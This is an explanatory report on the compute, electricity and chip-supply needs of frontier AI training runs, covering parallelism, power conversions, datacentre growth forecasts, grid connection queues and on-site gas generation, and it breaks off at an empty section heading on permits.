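# Training frontier AI models across several datacentres: power, chip supply and the limits of a single site

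## What does a frontier training run need from a datacentre?

A large language model is a program whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, a cluster of computers runs vast amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts the parameters slightly after each portion. The computers do this arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips built for neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Datacentres house these chips and supply electricity, cooling and network links.

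Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators working on one computation for weeks or months. That many chips can draw as much electricity as a city, and few places on the grid can supply it. Developers can build bigger campuses, spread one run across several campuses, or change the training method so that distant chips exchange less data. How well each option works depends on how much the chips have to communicate and how much power they draw.

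### One training step

Training is a long series of nearly identical steps. Each step uses a batch, a sample of the training data measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an October 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI. Each group of chips takes a share of the batch. In the forward pass, the group runs its tokens through the model, which predicts each next token, and the software measures the error in the predictions. In the backward pass, the calculation runs through the model's layers in reverse to produce the gradient, which lists the adjustment to each parameter that would reduce the error.

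Each group now has a different gradient because it processed different data. The groups combine their gradients through an all-reduce, a communication pattern that leaves every group with the sum of all the gradients. The optimiser, a rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, then updates each copy of the model. The copies are now identical again, and the next batch can start.

If a group skipped the exchange, its copy of the model would drift away from the others, so the chips synchronise at every step and all wait for the slowest. (Low-communication training, covered later, allows some drift on purpose.) Developers cannot avoid this by using enormous batches and synchronising rarely, because beyond the critical batch size the extra data makes the gradient more accurate but speeds up learning very little.

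Chips must also communicate within each step, because a frontier model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the memory needed to train a 405-billion-parameter Llama model at nearly 13,000 GB: 810 GB for the parameters, 1,620 GB for gradients, 4,860 GB for the optimiser's records, and 5,575 GB for intermediate results that the backward pass will reuse. An Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024, holds 80 GB, so a single copy of this model occupies at least 160 of them, which have to pass partial results to one another throughout the step.

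### Ways to divide the work

**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups work independently until they combine their gradients.

**Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrix multiplications within a layer across chips. Each chip computes part of the result, and the chips must combine the parts before the calculation can continue. They do this many times in every forward and backward pass.

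**Pipeline parallelism** splits the model by layers. One group of chips runs the first few layers and passes its output to the group running the next few. Groups exchange smaller messages, and only with their neighbours, but some chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

Many recent models also use expert parallelism. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Engineers place the experts on different chips, so tokens must travel to their experts and back at each layer that contains experts.

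Large runs combine all of these methods, and the speed of the network links determines where each is used. Inside a rack of Nvidia's recent GB200 system, 72 chips share very fast links, while connections between servers offer roughly a fifth to a tenth of that bandwidth. Tensor and expert parallelism belong on the fast links. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* notes that when DeepSeek-V3's experts span several servers, unoptimised traffic between them can take up to 60% of training time. Meta's engineers put pipeline and data parallelism on the outermost, slowest part of the network (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Data parallelism is the natural choice for long distances because, although it exchanges a lot of data, most of the transfer can take place while the chips are still calculating.

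### Buildings, sites and several sites

Distance affects the network even within one campus. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built for its Llama 4 models, and reports that a training cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings. Compared with the delay between two chips in the same rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks in one zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. Bandwidth holds up better, because Meta gave the links between buildings the same ratio of capacity to demand as the links between zones.

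News reports and company statements use "datacentre" for both a single building and a whole campus, so claims about "training across datacentres" are hard to interpret. Here, a *site* means one campus, a group of nearby buildings that share a local power supply. A *multi-building run* uses several buildings at one site. A *multi-site run* uses several sites, which may be tens to thousands of kilometres apart, and unlike a multi-building run it can draw on more than one local power supply.

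Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several datacentres, but Epoch AI suspects that these were two to four neighbouring buildings, so the run may have taken place at a single site. Epoch AI inferred this from the probable size of the run, and Google has not confirmed it.

A training run may use only part of a site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists facilities at building or campus level and cautions that one facility may serve many workloads and several users at once.

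### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving

The step described above is typical of *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of data. Pretraining requires closer coordination between chips than any other large computing job.

*Reinforcement learning* usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores these attempts (called rollouts), and a training step makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating rollouts takes much of the computing but requires no exchange of gradients, so it is easier to spread across datacentres.

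*Serving*, or inference, means running the finished model for users. Each request uses a small group of chips and needs a fast response. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a chatbot response at around 10¹⁴ calculations and a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶. One run takes about as much computation as a trillion responses, but the responses can be computed at many unconnected sites.

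Epoch AI's estimates, which Ostrovsky reproduces, put final training runs below 25% of research computing spending at each of three developers (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai). The rest goes on experiments, dead ends and models that nobody releases. The calculations below assume pretraining because it is the hardest case for a datacentre.

### How much arithmetic a run needs

Engineers count training work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and chip speed in FLOP/s. The first formula gives the demand:

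**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 685 billion. The formula undercounts for very long inputs because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which takes a growing share of the computation as inputs get longer.

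Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and at least 30 trillion training tokens, so its training compute works out to 6 × (2.88 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second formula gives the supply:

**FLOP delivered = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak rate that goes into useful training arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, other chips or memory. The peak rate depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its database of AI datacentres. NVIDIA lists 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits for a GB200 rack, but that figure assumes the chips skip zeros, a shortcut that training runs do not use. Without it, the peak is half as high, at 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per rack, or 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s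 per chip.

At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips deliver about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, they could do the arithmetic for training Behemoth in about four days.

### From chips to electricity

A GB200 rack draws 132 kW. Epoch AI adds 10% for other computing equipment, mainly networking, and multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and electrical losses:

132 kW × 1.1 × 1.35 ≈ 196 kW per rack, or 2.7 kW per chip.

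By this calculation, 100,000 chips need about 270 MW and a million need about 2.7 GW. Both figures are for *facility power*, which is all the electricity a datacentre draws. Many published figures instead give *IT power*, which leaves out cooling and losses. Epoch AI estimates that the two typically differ by 20–50%.

Epoch AI has since revised its overheads. It now adds 14% for other computing equipment and multiplies by a factor for cooling and losses, which is 1.2 at the largest cloud companies, which run efficient buildings, and 1.4 elsewhere. The same rack then needs between 181 and 211 kW, or 2.5 to 2.9 kW per chip, so the 2025 figure is in the middle of that range. Epoch AI calculates that the accelerators use only about 40% of facility power at the higher overhead.

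These numbers are for peak capacity, the amount a developer has to secure from a utility or a power plant. Average consumption is lower, typically 60–80% of capacity according to Epoch AI, because chips are sometimes idle and need maintenance.

### What one gigawatt buys

One gigawatt of facility power runs about 5,100 GB200 racks, or 367,000 chips. Their combined peak is 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Epoch AI rounds to 2 × 10²¹ in its design for a hypothetical 10 GW run. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, the chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch considered the largest training run as of October 2025.

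Another common unit is the H100-equivalent, the 8-bit peak rate of one H100, or 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A gigawatt of GB200 racks provides about 930,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 MW of IT power, which implies roughly 1.15 GW of facility power. These figures fit the conversion, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because Epoch AI often infers the number of chips at a site from its power.

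Utilisation is the least certain assumption. Epoch AI found values from 17% to 55% in past runs and chose 30%. NVIDIA's measurements suggest that this is a little high for 8-bit training. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that DeepSeek-V3 trained on 256 GB200 chips at 857 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip with 16-bit numbers and 1,048 × 10¹² with 8-bit numbers. Moving to 8 bits doubled the peak rate but raised the useful rate by only 22%, so utilisation fell from 34% to 21%. At 21%, the gigawatt delivers 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These were carefully tuned tests on a few hundred chips, with none of the failures that would occur in a long run on hundreds of thousands.

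Newer hardware raises the result, but by less than the advertised speeds suggest. The GB300, the successor to the GB200, has the same peak 8-bit speed but a higher power limit of 1,400 W per chip, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. On these specifications, it does not increase the amount of 8-bit arithmetic that a gigawatt can support.

The next generation, Vera Rubin, is now in full production. Its 72-chip rack peaks at 1,260 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 3.5 times the GB200 figure, but Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, put the rack's power at 180–220 kW, depending on how hard the operator runs the chips. NVIDIA advertises 40,000 of the new chips in a 100 MW datacentre, or 2.5 kW per chip. The rack alone draws that much per chip at its lower setting, which leaves almost nothing for cooling unless the operator runs the chips at even lower power.

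| Hardware and power assumption | Peak 8-bit FLOP/s per gigawatt | FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, Epoch AI's 2025 overheads | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Vera Rubin at 220 kW per rack, same overheads | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Vera Rubin at 180 kW per rack, same overheads | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's 100 MW design times ten | 7.0 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |

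A gigawatt of Vera Rubin can therefore do two to four times as much 8-bit training as a gigawatt of GB200, if utilisation holds. Utilisation may fall, because Chu and colleagues note that memory bandwidth rose only about 2.8 times, less than the 8-bit peak rate, which makes it harder to keep the faster chip supplied with data. A developer who stays with 16-bit numbers gains much less, because the chip's peak 16-bit rate rose only 1.6 times. Over the longer run, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year, enough to double the arithmetic per gigawatt about every two years.

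## Why have training clusters grown to hundreds of thousands of accelerators?

The computation used in the largest training runs has typically grown about sixteenfold every two years, far faster than hardware efficiency. Developers have made up the difference with more chips, longer runs and more power.

### From 22 MW to more than a gigawatt

In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 13 MW, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew 22 MW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the electricity sector. Nvidia's A100, the standard accelerator of the time, draws up to 400 W. Other server equipment roughly doubles that, and cooling and losses add another 10–30%, so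 22 MW could run 21,000 to 25,000 A100s. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak 8-bit performance, so the cluster was equivalent to about 7,000 or 8,000 H100s.

By September 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, its site in Memphis, Tennessee. (xAI has since become part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI.) Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has grown 3.3 times per year since Colossus 1 opened, doubling about every seven months.

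| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 cluster | 7,000–8,000 | 22 (facility) |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 150 (facility) |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 280 (facility) |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | ≈380 (IT) |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | ≈310 (IT) |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | ≈600 (IT) |
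| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 | ≈870 (IT) |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus (several buildings) | 760,000 | ≈670 (IT) |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 (IT) |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 (IT) |

The power values marked ≈ assume that each site's power rose in proportion to its computing capacity. With Epoch AI's usual overheads, Colossus 2 needs 1.5 to 1.7 GW of facility power.

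The last row is recent. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle at 1,037 MW, and a later update moved it into first place. The ranking also depends on the measure. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle ahead of OpenAI's Abilene campus in power but well behind in computing capacity, with 818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000, because New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's recent ones.

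The seven-month doubling time is estimated from only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied its estimates at random within their error ranges, the fitted growth rate was between 2.3 and 5.1 times per year in 90% of cases. But the central trend line Epoch fitted in June 2026 reaches about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in November, very close to the new figure for Colossus 2.

H100-equivalents measure capacity, so they overstate the number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, which describes 110,000 GB200 chips and at least 330,000 of the newer GB300s at the site by mid-2026. Each of these chips counts as about 2.5 H100s. If the chips SpaceXAI has added since are similar, Colossus 2 now holds about 580,000 chips, roughly 25 times as many as GPT-4's cluster had. Each has eight times the peak speed of a chip in that cluster and draws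 about three times the power, so together they have 200 times the capacity and use 70 to 80 times the power.

Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents in February 2027. It doesn't expect a much larger site until late that year, and it projects that Meta's Hyperion campus will reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch describes this as a return to trend, although Hyperion would still be about 30% below the central trend line.

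### Growth in training compute, factor by factor

Developers want more training compute because it reliably produces better models. As compute increases, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, that has held over many orders of magnitude. EPRI finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown by a factor of 4.2 per year since 2018 (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9).

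Developers have used more efficient algorithms to build better models rather than to reduce their demand for chips. EPRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. Yet after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models in early 2025 with about a tenth of the training compute, every large US cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year.

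The supply formula (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time) is a product, so the growth rates of its terms multiply. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of them for the ten largest models at any time since 2018:

- peak speed per chip grew 1.41 times per year;
- training time grew 1.53 times per year;
- the number of chips grew 1.69 times per year.

These three growth factors multiply to 3.65, a little less than the measured growth in training compute, because many models lack data for one of them. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add instead of multiplying, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third and chip speed for the rest. Utilisation may have added another 10% per year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

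### How much power the largest run will need

Faster chips often draw more power, so a forecast of electricity demand has to use energy efficiency, the arithmetic per unit of energy, in place of chip speed. A run's energy is its training compute divided by efficiency, and its power is that energy divided by its length. In growth rates:

**growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)**

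Compute grows 4 times per year, efficiency 1.4 times and run length 1.26 times, so power grows 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) ≈ 2.27 times per year. EPRI directly measured growth of 2.2 times per year for the largest models since 2018. EPRI changes two of the inputs for the years to 2030.

| Factor | Past growth per year | EPRI's assumption to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 4.2× (range 3.6–4.9×) |
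| Energy efficiency | 1.26–1.40× | 1.33–1.52× |
| Run length | 1.26–1.50× | 1.10–1.20× |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2× | 2.2–2.9× |

Efficiency improved by 26% per year between 2010 and 2023 across a broad set of 47 GPUs, and has improved by 40% per year since 2019 across nine widely used AI chips. EPRI takes the average of these two historical rates, 33%, as its low assumption. Its high assumption adds a one-time doubling of efficiency from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training. Spread over five years, that doubling is equivalent to about 15% per year, which compounds with the 33% to give about 52% per year.

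That high assumption now looks optimistic. The 22% gain in useful speed that NVIDIA measured on DeepSeek-V3 is worth 4% per year over five years, not 15%. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits lower precision with an eightfold reduction in power requirements over ten years, compared with twelvefold from better hardware and fourfold from longer runs. But a developer can make each cut in precision only once, and most frontier training has already moved to 8 bits.

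Power grows most slowly under the high assumptions for efficiency and run length, at 4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3 times per year. The low assumptions give 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9. EPRI also drew many random combinations from the three ranges and got a central result of 2.6 times per year, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9. If NVIDIA's 22% replaces the full doubling, the slowest case rises from 2.3 to about 2.5.

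EPRI puts the largest training run in early 2025 at about 100 MW and projects a range of 4–16 GW for 2030. Growth of 2.2 times per year would reach 4 GW after roughly four and three-quarter years, and growth of 2.9 times per year would reach 16 GW. Another three months of growth would raise the range to 5–20 GW. At 16 GW, one training run would need more than 1% of all US generating capacity.

EPRI's forecast is of demand for power. EPRI didn't model whether utilities could supply it, and assumes developers will keep paying. Colossus 1 cost an estimated $7 billion, and Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion as of June 2026. If the trend continued, a single cluster in 2030 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

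### Why longer runs cannot help much more

A developer can do the same training with fewer chips by running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours to train. Including overheads, its figures imply peak power of 1.7 kW per chip. The training would therefore take 102 days on 100,000 chips with a peak of 170 MW, or 51 days on 200,000 chips with a peak of 340 MW.

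Developers have already made training runs much longer. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train, and Grok 3 may have taken 120. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier language-model runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 per year since 2020, and argues that this growth has to stop soon.

Suppose a developer plans to finish on a fixed date and commits to the best chips and algorithms available when the run begins. An earlier start gives more computing time but locks in older technology. If technology improves exponentially at rate *g*, the value of a run of length *T* is proportional to

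**T × e^(−gT)**

which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3 times per year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35 times. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, and the best length is 1/1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A competitor who starts later with newer technology can beat any longer run by the same finishing date.

The 90% interval for this limit is 6 to 14 months, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress vary. An older version of the analysis, which EPRI cites, put the maximum at 14 to 15 months. If the recent trend continues, training runs would reach the newer limit around May 2027. Commercial pressure may keep runs shorter than that, because leading developers release new models every few months and a nine-month run delays everything that depends on it.

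Extending a training run from 100 days to the limit of 8.6 months multiplies its computation by just 2.6, and a developer can do this only once. EPRI expects a smaller increase, to about 200 days by 2030, a doubling over five years. At 4.2 times per year, training compute would grow 1,300-fold in the same period.

If runs stopped getting longer and lower precision gave no further help, power would have to grow by a factor of about 3.2 per year (4.2 ÷ 1.33) to keep compute on trend. Developers might instead accept slower growth in compute. EPRI recognises this problem with treating the factors as independent, so it also gives a simpler forecast that extends the historical growth in power of 2.2 times per year and ends near the bottom of the 4–16 GW range.

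### The largest site and the largest run

Epoch AI's definition of a datacentre doesn't require its buildings to be networked together, so a site's capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a training run there.

Three companies use Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, the coding-tool company Cursor, and Anthropic, which competes with SpaceXAI. SpaceX wrote in its stock-market filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceXAI also divides its own share among several models. According to *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (alby13, 2026), Musk announced in April 2026, when the site had about 556,000 H100-equivalents, that SpaceXAI was training seven models there at once. They ranged from an image and video generator to a language model with 10 trillion parameters.

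Other developers also divide their chips among many jobs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times the capacity of the largest site it was using. About half of its computing in 2025 went to serving users. Final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026).

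The largest known training run as of late 2026 produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. It used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database. At 30% utilisation, all of Colossus 2 could do about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, eight times as much. At the 21% that NVIDIA's tests imply for 8-bit training, it could do between five and six times as much. The table applies the 30% figure to earlier record runs, using training compute estimates from EPRI for GPT-4 and from Epoch AI for GPT-4.5 and the Grok models.

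| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 hours |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 7 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 12 days |

The eightfold gap overstates the spare capacity, because it compares GPT-6 Astra's training compute with the capacity of a site that kept growing after the training ended. At the start of 2026, the largest site had 470,000 H100-equivalents and could do 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, only two and a half times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

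The run may have been even larger relative to OpenAI's own campuses. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to ずんこ。 (2026), in *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた*, an article on a Japanese games site. If these were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100s, need 270 MW and could finish the training run in ten or eleven weeks at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus also had 250,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026. A run of this size would therefore have needed most of Abilene at the time, though the match doesn't establish where OpenAI trained the model.

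Known training runs have grown more slowly than the trend of 4.2 times per year. GPT-6 Astra used 1.9 times as much compute as Grok 4 did fourteen months earlier, while growth at the trend rate would have meant more than five times as much. The gap may reflect missing data, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. A developer could therefore have completed a larger run without outsiders knowing its size.

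If training runs returned to the trend, they would soon need about as much computing capacity as the largest sites have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) calculates that the largest run of late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that the capacity of the largest single site will rise from 2.0 million in October of that year to 3.5 million in November, so such a run would need most of the largest site in the world, or several smaller ones.

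## What stops a single site from getting more power?

By the conversions above, 3.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 1.5 GW of facility power with Vera Rubin racks at their lower power setting, or 3.8 GW with GB200s. The largest AI datacentres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Bringing that much electricity to one site usually takes longer.

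### The wait for a grid connection

A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility or to the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand across many utilities' networks. Engineers simulate the network with the new load added, typically at the hours of highest demand and with a major line or power plant out of service. If the simulation shows an overloaded line or transformer, the developer has to wait for an upgrade and often pay for it. Operators have traditionally taken requests in order of arrival, so when one applicant drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for everyone behind it.

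Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that requests for more than 200 MW took over 55 months to process. At that pace, a developer who applied in December 2026 would get power in July 2031, more than two and a half years after the buildings could be ready. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait at more than five years in some regions.

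Speculation makes grid connection queues longer. Asking for a connection used to cost almost nothing, so developers filed requests for campuses they might never build, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026).

New power plants also have to queue to connect to the grid. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid from the US mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, has 715 generation projects totalling 201.5 GW in the first round of its reformed process, according to Power Magazine. Its auction for 2028/2029 left it 6.8 GW short of the generating capacity it needs, even counting the plants that new customers would bring. The shortfall is about four times the facility power of Colossus 2. A datacentre in PJM's territory could therefore have a finished connection and still lack firm supply.

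### Transmission lines and customers who may leave

A higher voltage lets a power line carry the same power with less current, so less energy is lost as heat. The highest-capacity corridors in the US carry two 765 kV circuits, which can deliver 6–7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. A 5 GW campus would use most of that capacity. Few possible sites are next to such a corridor, and a new one needs land and permits along its whole route. China, India and the EU have built high-voltage direct-current links, some of which carry more than 10 GW, so the US limit comes from its older network rather than from physics.

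John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility company NextEra, said in 2024 that some places could readily support a 1 GW datacentre but that 5 GW would "take some work". Larry Ellison of Oracle, which is developing OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, said the site could grow to 20 buildings, but the Texas grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready, The Information reported. Eight buildings account for the planned 1.2 GW, so 20 would need about 3 GW.

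Utilities also worry about who pays if the customer leaves. A utility recovers the cost of a substation or power line over decades through its customers' bills. An AI developer that wants several gigawatts now may go bankrupt or move elsewhere in five years. The utility would then have to charge its other customers or take the loss. Epoch AI suggests that this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger technology companies to build their datacentres. This risk also favours moderately sized sites over huge ones, because a utility can find a new customer for 300 MW more easily than for 5 GW.

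### Turbines and transformers

Money can't immediately fix a shortage of equipment. Newkirk and colleagues report multi-year backlogs for transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel in transformer cores. They put the wait for a new gas turbine at four to seven years, depending on the model. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers became so hard to get that the company almost considered assembling its own.

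These shortages affect developers who build off-grid power plants as well as those who connect to the grid. A private plant needs turbines or other generators, plus transformers and breakers to deliver its power to the chips.

### Generating power on site

Developers who can't wait for the grid can make their own electricity, usually from natural gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity that developers plan as their datacentres' own supply. That total mostly reflects what they intend to build. The world's AI datacentres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and turbine makers could not deliver six times that amount quickly.

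The main technologies differ in output, delivery time and cost. Large gas turbines produce hundreds of megawatts each and burn fuel efficiently, but they have the longest waiting lists. Smaller turbines and piston engines arrive sooner, but a site needs many more of them. One Meta project in Texas will connect more than 800 small units, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*, which attributes such unusual choices to the turbine shortage. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. They come in small modules and pollute the local air less, but they tend to cost more per kilowatt, and their cells wear out.

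Batteries only store energy. They can cover a short outage or carry solar power into the night. The battery unit that Newkirk and colleagues model delivers 60 MW for four hours, or 240 MWh, so a 1 GW site would need 58 of them to get through a 14-hour winter night.

Developers often combine on-site power with a grid connection. xAI started Colossus 1 in Memphis on its own generators. By October 2025, the site ran on grid electricity at off-peak times and switched back to its own plant when regional demand was high, according to Epoch AI. For Colossus 2, xAI placed gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Meta is building two gas plants in Ohio that will supply 400 MW of the 1 GW a datacentre there will use.

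Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators, according to the *Financial Times* (reported in Hong, 2026, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*). The newspaper relied on one person with knowledge of the deal, and both companies declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). It is not publicly known where Anthropic will use the generators.

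When Anthropic bought gas turbine generators from OnePWR Solutions, it paid partly for a place in the queue. OnePWR had ordered them from Caterpillar about two years earlier but lacked the money to complete the purchase. Anthropic expects to receive them within two years, up to about four years after the original order. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* puts the wait for a new order at six years.

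Anthropic's price for generators works out to $2 million per megawatt, including the engineering and construction work to install them but not the fuel. In Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW cluster, the buildings cost about $90 billion and the racks about $150 billion, or $24 million per megawatt together. Generators at Anthropic's price would add about 8% to that cost.

### Why developers pay more for speed

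It can also be worth paying several times the normal price for electricity if that lets the chips start a year or two sooner. The estimated cost of Colossus 2 is $35.8 billion. Spread over five years, that is $7.2 billion a year, or between $620 and $720 for every megawatt-hour the site could use.

Newkirk and colleagues modelled this trade-off for AI datacentres across the continental US. They compared a grid connection, an isolated gas plant with diesel backup, and two kinds of isolated solar plant with batteries. For each option, they added the cost of energy to the value of the computing lost while the developer waits for power.

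One of the solar designs converts its output to alternating current, which the grid uses. The other keeps direct current throughout, which avoids some equipment and losses and lowers costs by 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. This implies average costs of roughly 50 cents for the first design and 41 cents for the second. The direct-current design was rarely the cheapest option on energy cost alone. With the value of time included, it was the cheapest in 85% of locations, because earlier work estimates that such a plant takes about two years to permit and build. That share fell to 55% under faster timelines for gas.

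Developers have mostly chosen gas anyway. Better Data Center Project estimates that renewables will supply less than 20% of the energy from proposed on-site projects by 2032. The model's result depends heavily on how long gas equipment takes to arrive, and a company that can buy someone else's order, as Anthropic did, waits less than in the model's standard case. A solar plant for a gigawatt site also needs thousands of hectares of land.

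### What limits private power plants

Gas supply is the hardest part to scale. At 40% efficiency, a 1 GW plant burns nearly 6 million cubic metres of gas a day, and at least 90% of US gas travels by pipeline, according to The Information. A large campus therefore needs a major pipeline with spare capacity. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that it expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity in places that allow on-site generation.

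In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI datacentre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. The Information describes one candidate, a gas plant of up to 4.4 GW at Homer City, Pennsylvania. The plant was still a prospect when a gas producer agreed to supply it.

An isolated plant also has to provide its own reserve. On the grid, hundreds of other plants make up for one that fails. An isolated plant needs spare generators, so 1.7 GW of generators can't reliably support 1.7 GW of load. According to Power Magazine, AI training sites aim to have power 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of outage a year. The magazine describes isolated power as an expensive stopgap, partly because AI companies lack a utility's skill at buying fuel and running plants efficiently. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene campus, plans to move it to grid power eventually.

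### Permits, lawsuits and local opposition

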